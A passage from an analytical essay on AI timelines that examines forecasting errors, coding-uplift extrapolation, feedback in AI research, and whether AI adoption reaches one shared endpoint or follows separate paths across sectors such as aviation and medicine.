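Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this charge and admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argue that their steps are general enough to cover the plausible routes and that their probabilities really are conditional. In an online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a reader objected that cheap AI and mass chip production tend to come together. The reply was that the 46 percent already took this into account and would otherwise be much lower. Conditioning can also lower a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that governments on the verge of AGI would be more likely to regulate and to go to war, so success at the technical steps makes some of the later ones harder. These are fair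 answers to the charge, but they do not show that the adjustments are large enough.

### The first sector and the last

A forecast that "AI will automate office work by 2040" could mean that at least one kind of office work will be automated by then, or that all kinds will be. Suppose ten kinds of office work each have a 50 percent chance of being automated by that date, independently of each other. Then the chance that at least one is automated is 99.9 percent, while the chance that all ten are is 0.1 percent.

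The same gap appears in years. If the wait in each of ten independent sectors follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 years and a sigma of 0.8, the first wait to end has a median of about 6 years and the last a median of about 66. Someone who sees the first wait end after 6 years and expects the others to end soon after will be decades too early for some sectors.

Sectors are not really independent, since the same few AI developers supply many of them. In a simple model of this dependence, a common event sometimes determines the outcome in all ten sectors at once, because a very general system arrives or because progress stops everywhere. Otherwise, the sectors are independent. The correlation between any two sectors then equals the probability of such an event.

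| Correlation between sectors | At least one automates | All ten automate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The gap can also close more slowly than this. Suppose each sector's score is the sum of a shared part and its own part, both equally variable and centred on zero, and the sector automates if its score is above zero. All ten automate only if every sector's own part is larger than the negative of the shared part. The negative of the shared part must then be the lowest of eleven draws, which has a chance of 1 in 11, or 9 percent. The chance that at least one sector automates is 10 in 11, or 91 percent. The correlation between any two sectors is one third here, and a common event with that probability would have put the chance of all ten at 17 percent. The size of the gap therefore depends on how sectors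 are linked as well as how strongly, and this is part of what the single-endpoint and multi-path views disagree about.

Experts give much later dates for full automation of labour than for machines that outperform people at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large survey in which the median dates were 2116 for full automation and 2047 for the machines. Part of the 69-year gap is time for adoption, because full automation requires firms to use the machines. Part may also come from how the survey worded the questions, but Sarma and colleagues estimate that rewording a question about the same milestone shifts the date by ten to fifteen years, which is too little to explain most of the gap.

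### Extending a trend to a threshold

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a three-parameter model that extends the trend in uplift until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. The model works with uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means no speedup at all. In Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates, uplift is 2x today, uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and the Automated Coder arrives at 20x. The formula is

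months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone falls in May 2028. Two inputs have obvious alternatives. Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and the AI Futures Project's full model has a median threshold of 32x.

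| | Threshold 20x | Threshold 32x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doubling every 5 months** | 21 months (May 2028) | 25 months (September 2028) |
| **Doubling every 3.5 months** | 15 months (November 2027) | 17 months (January 2028) |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling, so it matters little. The starting point matters much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on today's uplift, based on a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks the study's estimates are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other inputs unchanged, the wait is 44 months from a starting point of 1.04x and 13 months from 4x, the average in Anthropic's April 2026 survey.

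The doubling time is also shaky. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. If employees exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time is unaffected. However, the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from differences between the surveys.

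Steady doubling has some theoretical support. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The uplift, or how many times as fast the work goes, is then 1/(1 − f), so an uplift of 20x would mean that AI does 95 percent of the work. Uplift minus one equals f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to remaining work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this rule for AI research and assumes that f follows a logistic S-curve as the effective computing power behind AI multiplies. If that power grows at a constant percentage rate, the ratio doubles at regular intervals. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get faster near the milestone, since it thinks AI will eventually do every coding task. A commenter on its blog suggested that uplift for programmers might instead stop rising.

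The AI Futures Project's earlier method extended a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR complains that one assumption about whether its doublings speed up can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The figures in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast show why. The time horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, and Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder was 10 working years, which is 16.3 doublings away. At 4.5 months per doubling that takes about 6 years. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it takes 3 years, and if each takes 10 percent more, 14. Both Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial probability to steady and to accelerating growth, and a 10 percent chance to slowing growth. (None of these figures includes AI speeding up its own development.)

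### Feedback between stages

Completing one stage can make the next go faster. In the example with four two-year stages, suppose each completed stage doubles the speed of the remaining work. The medians become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and their sum falls from 8 years to 3.75.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume much stronger feedback. They estimated how long each stage would take if people did all the research with a fixed amount of hardware: 4 years from the superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best human researchers, 19 years from there to a vastly better researcher, and 95 more years to superintelligence. Later stages take longer because each improvement needs more work. But they also estimated that AI would make software research 5 times as fast at the start of the first stage, and 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast by the ends of the three stages. This shortens the stages to the 0.3, 0.3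 and 0.16 years mentioned earlier, though the range for the last stage still runs from 0.01 years to more than 100.

Multiplying moderate-sounding factors can overstate how much AI would speed up AI research, which is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried listing the separate ways AI would speed up the work, such as better experiments and less wasted computing power, and multiplied the factors to get 417x. Two other methods gave 26x and 24x, so they rejected the first result as too high and settled on 25x. A survey of five current or former employees of AI companies produced a similar gap. Their estimates for individual factors multiplied to about 14x on average, but when asked directly about the overall speedup, they said about 5x. A stage that would take people ten years takes two years at 5x and under nine months at 14x.

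A coding mistake made Lifland and Jurkovic's model overstate feedback. They meant the speedup from AI to grow slowly at first, rising from 1.1x to 1.87x by the halfway point and ending at 8.5x. The code instead made it 3.06x at the halfway point, which put the model's median for the superhuman coder about nine months too early. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, its dates for full coding automation moved 3 to 5 years later, largely because the new model assumed smaller speedups before that milestone. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

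### Which errors make forecasts early, and which late

| Error | Effect on the forecast | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding medians of skewed stages | Too early | 8 years instead of 10 |
| Underestimating one's own work | Too early | 34 days instead of 56 |
| Leaving out stages | Too early | Gaps found only after AI crosses the listed ones |
| Treating likely steps as a likely outcome | Too early | 80% instead of 41% |
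| Taking the first sector for all of them | Too early | 6 years instead of 66 |
| Ignoring what earlier successes imply | Too late | 41% instead of 61% |
| Leaving out alternative routes | Too late | 41% instead of 65% |
| Ignoring feedback | Too late | 8 years instead of 3.75 |
| Overstating feedback | Too early | 14x instead of 5x |

Most errors that make forecasts too late come from multiplying probabilities. Forecasts that date each stage usually add durations instead, so they are more prone to errors that make them too early. The main exception is ignoring feedback, which makes them too late and can outweigh the other errors. In the four-stage example, adding medians makes the forecast about 2 years too early, while ignoring a doubling of speed after each stage makes it more than 4 years too late.

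## The argument that AI development leads to a single endpoint

The AI Futures Project's milestones run from automated coding to superintelligence, and none is about hospitals, courts or building sites. Concluding from such milestones that the whole economy will reach a shared endpoint requires a further argument, which has four premises.

1. One general AI system improves at most tasks together, so progress in one field comes with progress in the others.
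2. Such a system can take over existing jobs without much redesign of the work around it.
3. Once AI does AI research, the remaining progress goes faster.
4. Competition forces every sector to adopt the system.

If all four are true, the single-endpoint view is right and differences between sectors are temporary.

The argument has two possible conclusions, which people often confuse. One is an endpoint of capability, where AI can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as the best people. The other is an endpoint of adoption, where the economy has actually handed that work over to AI. Generality and faster research would be enough for the first, but the second also requires the claims about jobs and competition.

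### Who holds it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much of this case in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company as a new remote colleague would, and thinks huge numbers of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. This speedup requires AI to automate only one job, AI research, and Aschenbrenner spends far less space on how nursing or the law would change.

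The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also mainly about capability, and they spread probability over many dates. *AI 2027* describes adoption too, including special economic zones where AI directs the building of a robot economy without the usual regulations, but it is one scenario of how things could go. Governments have to suspend the rules first, which also suggests that the project didn't expect ordinary competition to be enough to build that economy.

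*AI is Not Normal Technology* defends the claimed endpoint of adoption more directly. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow diffusion, but argues that the slow pace reflects how institutions work and is no evidence of what the economy will look like in fifty years. The essay says that "Slow as it may begin, diffusion will happen" and that it is unclear which jobs would survive. Its author holds this part of the view "very weakly" compared with the rest.

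### Does one system improve at everything together?

Generality matters because it leaves displaced workers without other jobs to move into. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do their next jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that an AI with general cognitive skills could do those jobs too, and they built a test of how close AI is to doing remote work.

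The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, video games, product designs and data analysis. Most come from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the input files, and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare the two versions and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

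In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, and the other five passed between 0.8 and 2.1 percent. Many failures were mundane. About 18 percent of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36 percent were incomplete, including videos that ran eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the model of that name, reports that the score was 41.3 percent by November 2026. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8 percent.

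A rise that fast across such varied work is good evidence for generality, but an average doesn't show how even the progress was. The model might finish two in five projects of every kind, or it might finish nearly all the audio, image and report-writing projects, where most of the few successes of 2025 were, and hardly any of the architecture projects. Anthropic lists results on fourteen tests, including coding, protein design, chart reading and simulated robotics, and the new models beat their predecessors on every one. The robotics score, for example, went from 27.6 to 64.9 percent. These results fit the premise, but the company could also have achieved them by training separately for each kind of task, with little benefit passing from one to another. In that case, a field for which nobody pays to collect training data could stay behind for a long time.

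Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for unevenness directly. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam, keeping only questions that at least one recent model had already answered wrongly. Across 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also exposed consistent weaknesses.

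Extra reasoning helped the models little on vision questions. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency as the share of question groups in which a model got all four questions right on four tries each. When they cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 points on vision questions. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

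The 73 percent figure overstates the models' weakness in vision. Images accompany 58 percent of the questions, so a model that was equally accurate with and without them would still make 58 percent of its errors on image questions. The figures imply that error rates are about twice as high on questions with images, which is a weakness but far from an inability to interpret them. The 73 percent also pools all 18 models, including small, cheap ones. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was as consistent on vision (90 percent) as on language and reasoning (89 percent).

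Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, consistency rose from 31 to 62 percent on vision, the weaker area, and from 82 to 83 percent on language and reasoning. So general systems seem to improve at most tasks, though at unequal rates, and at least one conspicuous gap is closing. Progress is harder to judge on work that these tests leave out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour, projects such as tutoring that need contact with the client, and jobs that require working in a team.

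### Fitting the system into existing jobs

Factories gained little from electric motors until they rearranged the work. Aschenbrenner's AI remote worker is supposed to avoid this problem by adapting to the company. It would read the company's manuals, join its calls and use its existing software, as a new employee does. Aschenbrenner expected such workers to arrive before firms had finished fitting weaker AI systems into their routines.

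This is most plausible in freelancing. The client already sends a brief to a stranger and gets files back, so the client's firm would hardly change if a machine did the work. An employee's job also includes working out what the brief should have been, which the index does not measure. In May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) quoted the AI researcher François Chollet's claim that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate", because it still needed supervision. The later score of 41.3 percent does not refute this, because it counts finished projects, not whole jobs.

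AI agents still often need human help, even at OpenAI, which has strong reasons to let them work alone. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on its own research staff, found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months. The need is falling quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) cites later company figures showing that agents completed 35 percent of tasks of that length without human help in October, up from 13 percent in March.

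Small error rates also matter more in a job than on a test. Suppose a job involves twenty routine steps a day and an AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets through a day without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra was 7 points on single tries but grew to 29 when Kelly and colleagues required consistency. Some employers can accept mistakes on one day in three. Others will keep a person to check the work, which means redesigning the job rather than simply giving it to an AI.

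### AI research that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company says this has not happened and is "not inevitable". Thompson reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark has put the chance that it will happen by 2028 at 60 percent.

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on performance, staffing and computing power, along with surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in computing power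 did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the added speed, AI alone had raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one.

Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from other companies lowers the central estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation. The exact factor is therefore very uncertain, but some acceleration looks likely.

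Measures of activity have grown much more than measures of progress. Anthropic says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. METR, by contrast, estimates that progress is at twice its old pace. OpenAI says activity outruns progress because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. EconoTimes reports estimates that agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25 percent in writing the code that serves finished models to users.

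The premise requires gains that lead to further gains, so a one-off speedup is not enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, suppose the pace of research is now twice the old one, and doubles each time researchers complete what used to be a year's progress. The first year's worth of progress takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. The total stays below 12 months no matter how many years' worth of progress are added. If the pace rises by only a quarter each time, the limit is 30 months. If it stays at twice the old pace, ten years' worth of progress takes five years.

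METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a single observed doubling fits all three versions of the calculation, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Faster research brings a common endpoint closer only if it also helps with the tasks that lag behind. If it mostly helps with work that a computer can check, the gap between software and teaching will widen.

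### Competition as a force for adoption

AI companies are visibly competing. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Companies can hold back to some degree. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. When it later restricted work on its Astra models, the computing power they used in the affected training fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

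However, a race to build AI forces others to use it only if they compete with each other. An accountancy firm that halves its costs with AI can undercut its rivals, who have to copy it or lose their clients. Competition has this effect where customers care mostly about price and quality, new firms can enter, and regulation and liability allow the change. A criminal court, by contrast, has no rival that can take its cases by ruling faster. A country with slow courts may lose some investment, but that pressure is much weaker than the threat of bankruptcy.

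Markets can also preserve human work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* discusses the economist Alex Imas's idea that people may spend a growing share of their money on things whose value depends on the person who provides them. The paper responds that tastes change, and that television and film now outsell theatre by at least twenty to one. But at exactly twenty to one, theatre still has nearly 5 percent of the combined market after about a century of competition with film, so adoption can have a ceiling even when the newer product dominates the market.

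### Is AGI definite enough to be an endpoint?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the idea of AGI is too contested to guide research. Two of the six traps they describe are relevant to the single-endpoint argument. In the "illusion of consensus", people use the same word without noticing that they want different things. "Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and the ability to learn any task at all. Two people who both expect AGI may therefore expect different things.

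A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by not using the word "intelligence". The forecast "AI will complete 95 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by 2030" does not depend on a theory of intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and argues that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow a ranking, since a person is plainly smarter than a mouse. That comparison is easy because the person is ahead on nearly everything that people mean by intelligence. Comparing people with current AI is harder, as the results on logic and counting show. It would become easy if AI passed people at every cognitive task. That is a definite enough endpoint once someone lists the tasks, and its date would depend on the task that took AI the longest.

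Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to AGI as a goal, but an industry can still be heading toward a poor goal. They describe a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead people to adopt goals with little merit. Their criticism therefore weakens vague forecasts of AGI more than it weakens the prediction that companies will build very general systems.

### Intelligence and autonomy

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the vision of autonomous systems that outperform people in one field after another. They argue that it treats intelligence as something a system has by itself, when intelligence is social and depends on relationships. They also argue that pursuing it means optimising systems to imitate people and concentrating power in an engineering elite. They would rather fund tools that help people cooperate, and cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital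 democracy project as successes.

Much of this is about what researchers should build, but it also suggests that people working with AI will keep an advantage over AI alone. The standard counterexample is chess. Garry Kasparov, who lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Cooperation may not require people either, since Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

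But chess has a fixed aim and an undisputed winner, whereas citizens who argue about a housing plan are partly working out what they want. The two endpoints are also easy to tell apart in chess, because computers have been far better than any person for many years and people still hold tournaments that computers may not enter.

### General ability as many services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes general ability from a general agent. Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", in which developers build systems for particular tasks, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit. One of these services develops new ones, so someone with an unfamiliar task can request a system for it, which largely automated research then produces. Together, the services could eventually perform every task at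 a superhuman level, without any single system having all the abilities or pursuing long-term goals of its own.

Drexler thus accepts that AI speeds up AI research, and even that it reaches the same endpoint of capability, but not that the result is a single system. Buyers could therefore adopt AI one service at a time. A hospital might buy services for reading scans and scheduling but leave difficult conversations to its doctors, and no AI system would be available to replace a doctor's whole job.

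Since 2019 the leading companies have mostly trained a few broad models for many uses. One model now writes software, reads charts and completes freelance projects, which counts against Drexler's expectation of how developers would reach general ability. The way companies sell these models is closer to the services he described. Anthropic automatically sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and life-science teams can apply for wider access. The owner of a general system can therefore offer different abilities to different customers.

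### If only some of the premises hold

| Premises that hold | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| Generality only | AI may eventually be able to do nearly all cognitive work, at no particular date |
| Faster AI research only | Rapid progress at some tasks, while others may fall further behind |
| Generality and faster research | An endpoint of capability, perhaps soon, with no conclusion about use |
| Generality and easy fit into jobs | Every sector could adopt AI cheaply, and some could decline |
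| Easy fit and competition, without generality | Automation where AI does the work well, and different outcomes elsewhere |
| All four | An endpoint of adoption that all sectors share |

The evidence for generality and faster research is stronger than the evidence for easy fit and competition, so the argument supports a single endpoint for capability better than a single endpoint for adoption. Easy fit and competition are most convincing for work that is assigned in a brief, delivered as a file and sold in an open market. Translation, illustration, bookkeeping and much programming could therefore well share an endpoint. For courts, schools and hospital wards, the argument so far shows only that AI may one day be able to do much of the work.

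## The argument that sectors follow separate paths

People who expect sectors to follow separate paths think that the speed of adoption depends on the steps that come after an AI system is capable of the work, and that these steps differ greatly between sectors. Even if a system could already do most of the desk work on a hospital ward or in a county court, the hospital and the court would still have to test it, buy it, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and change how their staff work.

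### Speed limits after the invention

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known version of this argument and describes what limits speed at every stage. Researchers concentrate on fashionable ideas and neglect others. Product developers have to turn a system that usually works into one that customers can rely on. Users then need time to learn what the product is good for, firms have to reorganise, and legislators sometimes have to change the law.

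The limits are tightest where errors can cause serious harm, because developers learn from a product's use but can't let it fail freely. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took two decades because road trials could expand only as fast as safety allowed.

Epic, which sells software to hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime or mistreat a child.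 Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, but another reason may be that modern models predict crime little better than old ones, so agencies lose little by keeping the old ones.

AI would spread differently across sectors because developers have to learn different things in each one. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy rules can stop a hospital from sharing what is written down. Developers therefore have to repeat the cycle of use and improvement in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex work, so ten years of progress in accountancy might do little to improve AI for maternity wards.

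Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will feel AI's effects "on different timescales in different sectors". This claim is about timing, so sectors could still reach the same endpoint. The future they describe looks much the same across the economy, with people spending more and more of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. This future differs from the endpoint in *AI 2027* mainly because people stay in control. Narayanan leaves more room for variety in a set of slides that compares AI to the internet, which decimated some professions and helped the vast majority.

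### Chatbots spread without any of this

Anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, and no firm has to change its buildings or contracts first. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20 percent after three years. This seems to be evidence against a theory in which diffusion takes decades.

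Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If 40 percent of workers also used it, the average user spent half an hour to three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it. A computer also cost much more than a free chatbot, so buying one was a stronger sign of commitment. These are fair points, although the figures are for 2024, when AI could do much less work unaided.

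Chatbots show that adoption can be very fast when people don't need anyone's permission and a bad answer does little harm. This counts against a general rule that technologies take decades to spread. It is consistent with the narrower claim that speed depends on the obstacles to adoption, and the multi-path view rests on that narrower claim.

### Four clocks

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), blames bad predictions on people who jump between time scales. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype about it can grow from nothing to advertisements on San Francisco's buses in months. Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment.

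Brooks's software example is the operating system Linux, a free version of the older system Unix. Its development began in 1991, and within five years every computer science graduate student had heard of it. Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Billions of mobile devices now run on it.

Research also has a "gold rush" phase, in which major improvements arrive every six months or so. A forecaster who expects hospitals to change as fast as new AI models appear is mistaking the pace of research for the pace of adoption. This warning is useful, but the evidence for the durations is weaker. Brooks picked the examples, and Linux had to displace operating systems that already worked, so many firms had little reason to hurry. Electrification took about half a century across the United States, but factories near cheap hydroelectric power changed much sooner.

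When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, especially with generative AI, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and attributed it to a wish to live in a special time. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't answer the question, because AI is improving unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), while a more powerful successor cost 15 cents. By contrast, electricity rates for American factories didn't fall substantially until more than thirty years after Edison's first power station.

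Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and risks come mostly from deployment.

That reply goes too far, because some of the limits depend on how good the AI is. A more reliable system passes its trials sooner and needs less checking. But better AI does not shorten a parliamentary term or a five-year lease, so rapid progress could widen the gaps between sectors for a while.

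### Fast capabilities, slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, for a total of twelve. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the total would fall to 8.4 years. Making discovery a hundred times as fast would reduce it only to about 8 years, but also halving the testing time would reduce it to about 4.

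Kapoor and colleagues treat such a bottleneck as the first thing to work on. They ask what stops researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators could change. But if reformers can remove a bottleneck, it delays AI adoption in a sector without changing the eventual outcome.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If this gap persists, sectors will differ in what AI can do for them as well as in how readily they use it.

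### Which frictions only delay

A friction merely delays adoption if it would disappear once AI did the work well enough and people knew it. If it would remain even then, it could limit adoption permanently.

| Friction | What would remove it | When it could hold permanently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low tolerance for errors | A record of fewer serious errors than people make | Hardly ever, though the record may take decades |
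| Tacit judgment | AI that learns how a workplace runs by working in it | When the judgment rests on personal trust |
| Cost of reorganising | New firms, or old equipment and contracts running out | When no new firm can enter |
| Liability | An insurer or supplier that accepts the risk | When the law wants a named person to answer |
| Regulation | AI that meets the required standard | When the rule reserves a decision for a person |
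| Demand for a human | A change in taste, or a large enough price gap | When the person is part of what the customer buys |

Better technology can satisfy some regulations but not others. If a rule requires a machine to be as safe as a person, engineers can meet it by making the machine safer. But no technical improvement can satisfy a rule that only a human judge may pass sentence, so that rule lasts as long as legislators want it to.

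Liability can keep a person in a job even when AI does most of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a human has to approve every AI decision, the human tends to approve them without checking, or a less safe competitor wins the business. For example, a radiologist who signs 400 reports a day without looking at the scans would still count as employed.

Some firms ignore the rules. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that nimble startups will use AI without following regulations, as Uber did with taxi laws, and outcompete everyone who complies. This can work when a firm can start trading before it resolves disputes with regulators, but not for an airline, whose aircraft need approval before they carry anyone.

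Frictions also vary within a sector. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025) compared health care, finance, energy and transport on a scale of AI capabilities. Most uses in finance were at the lower levels, but some systems for trading, risk management and customer service showed signs of higher ones.

### Why airliners have two pilots

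Autopilots can steer an airliner through complex airspace and land it in poor visibility. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists the need for quick decisions in unplanned situations as one of the reasons airliners still carry a second pilot.

Manufacturers have proposed flying with fewer than two pilots at the controls. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, studied two versions of this idea. In one, a single pilot flies the cruise phase while the other sleeps. In the other, the aircraft has only one pilot. EASA's test for the first version was whether it could be as safe as having two pilots fly together. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that level of safety for one-pilot crews with current cockpits.

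EASA found that equal safety was unproven, not that one pilot is more dangerous, and proof is hard to get when accidents are rare. Suppose two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in every 5 million flights. If the fatal accident rate per flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flights without one is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is 3. To show with 95 percent confidence that single-pilot flights are at least as safe, airlines would need 3 × 5 million, or 15 million, flights without a fatal accident. That would take 41 years at 1,000 flights a day and four years at 10,000, but no regulator would allow 10,000 a day before seeing the evidence.

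Simulators, engineering analysis, data on minor incidents and flights without passengers can replace some of that flying. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East cites EASA's expectation that full autonomy in commercial aviation is unlikely until after 2050, but expects cargo and military aircraft to become fully autonomous much sooner. It reports that Reliable Robotics is starting with those aircraft to build trust. EASA is also moving toward separate requirements for different uses of AI, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

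By contrast, in September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series business jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that within a month the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, was supporting a search for alternatives, which could include certifying modified aircraft.

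Although none of this concerned AI, it shows that the number of pilots depends on whether regulators trust the operators, and that it can rise as well as fall. For passenger airliners, the evidence so far points to a long lag, since better cockpits might meet the standard of equivalent safety. Once that safety is proven, only passengers' wish for a human pilot could remain as an obstacle, and cheaper tickets might weaken that too.

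### Radiology after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

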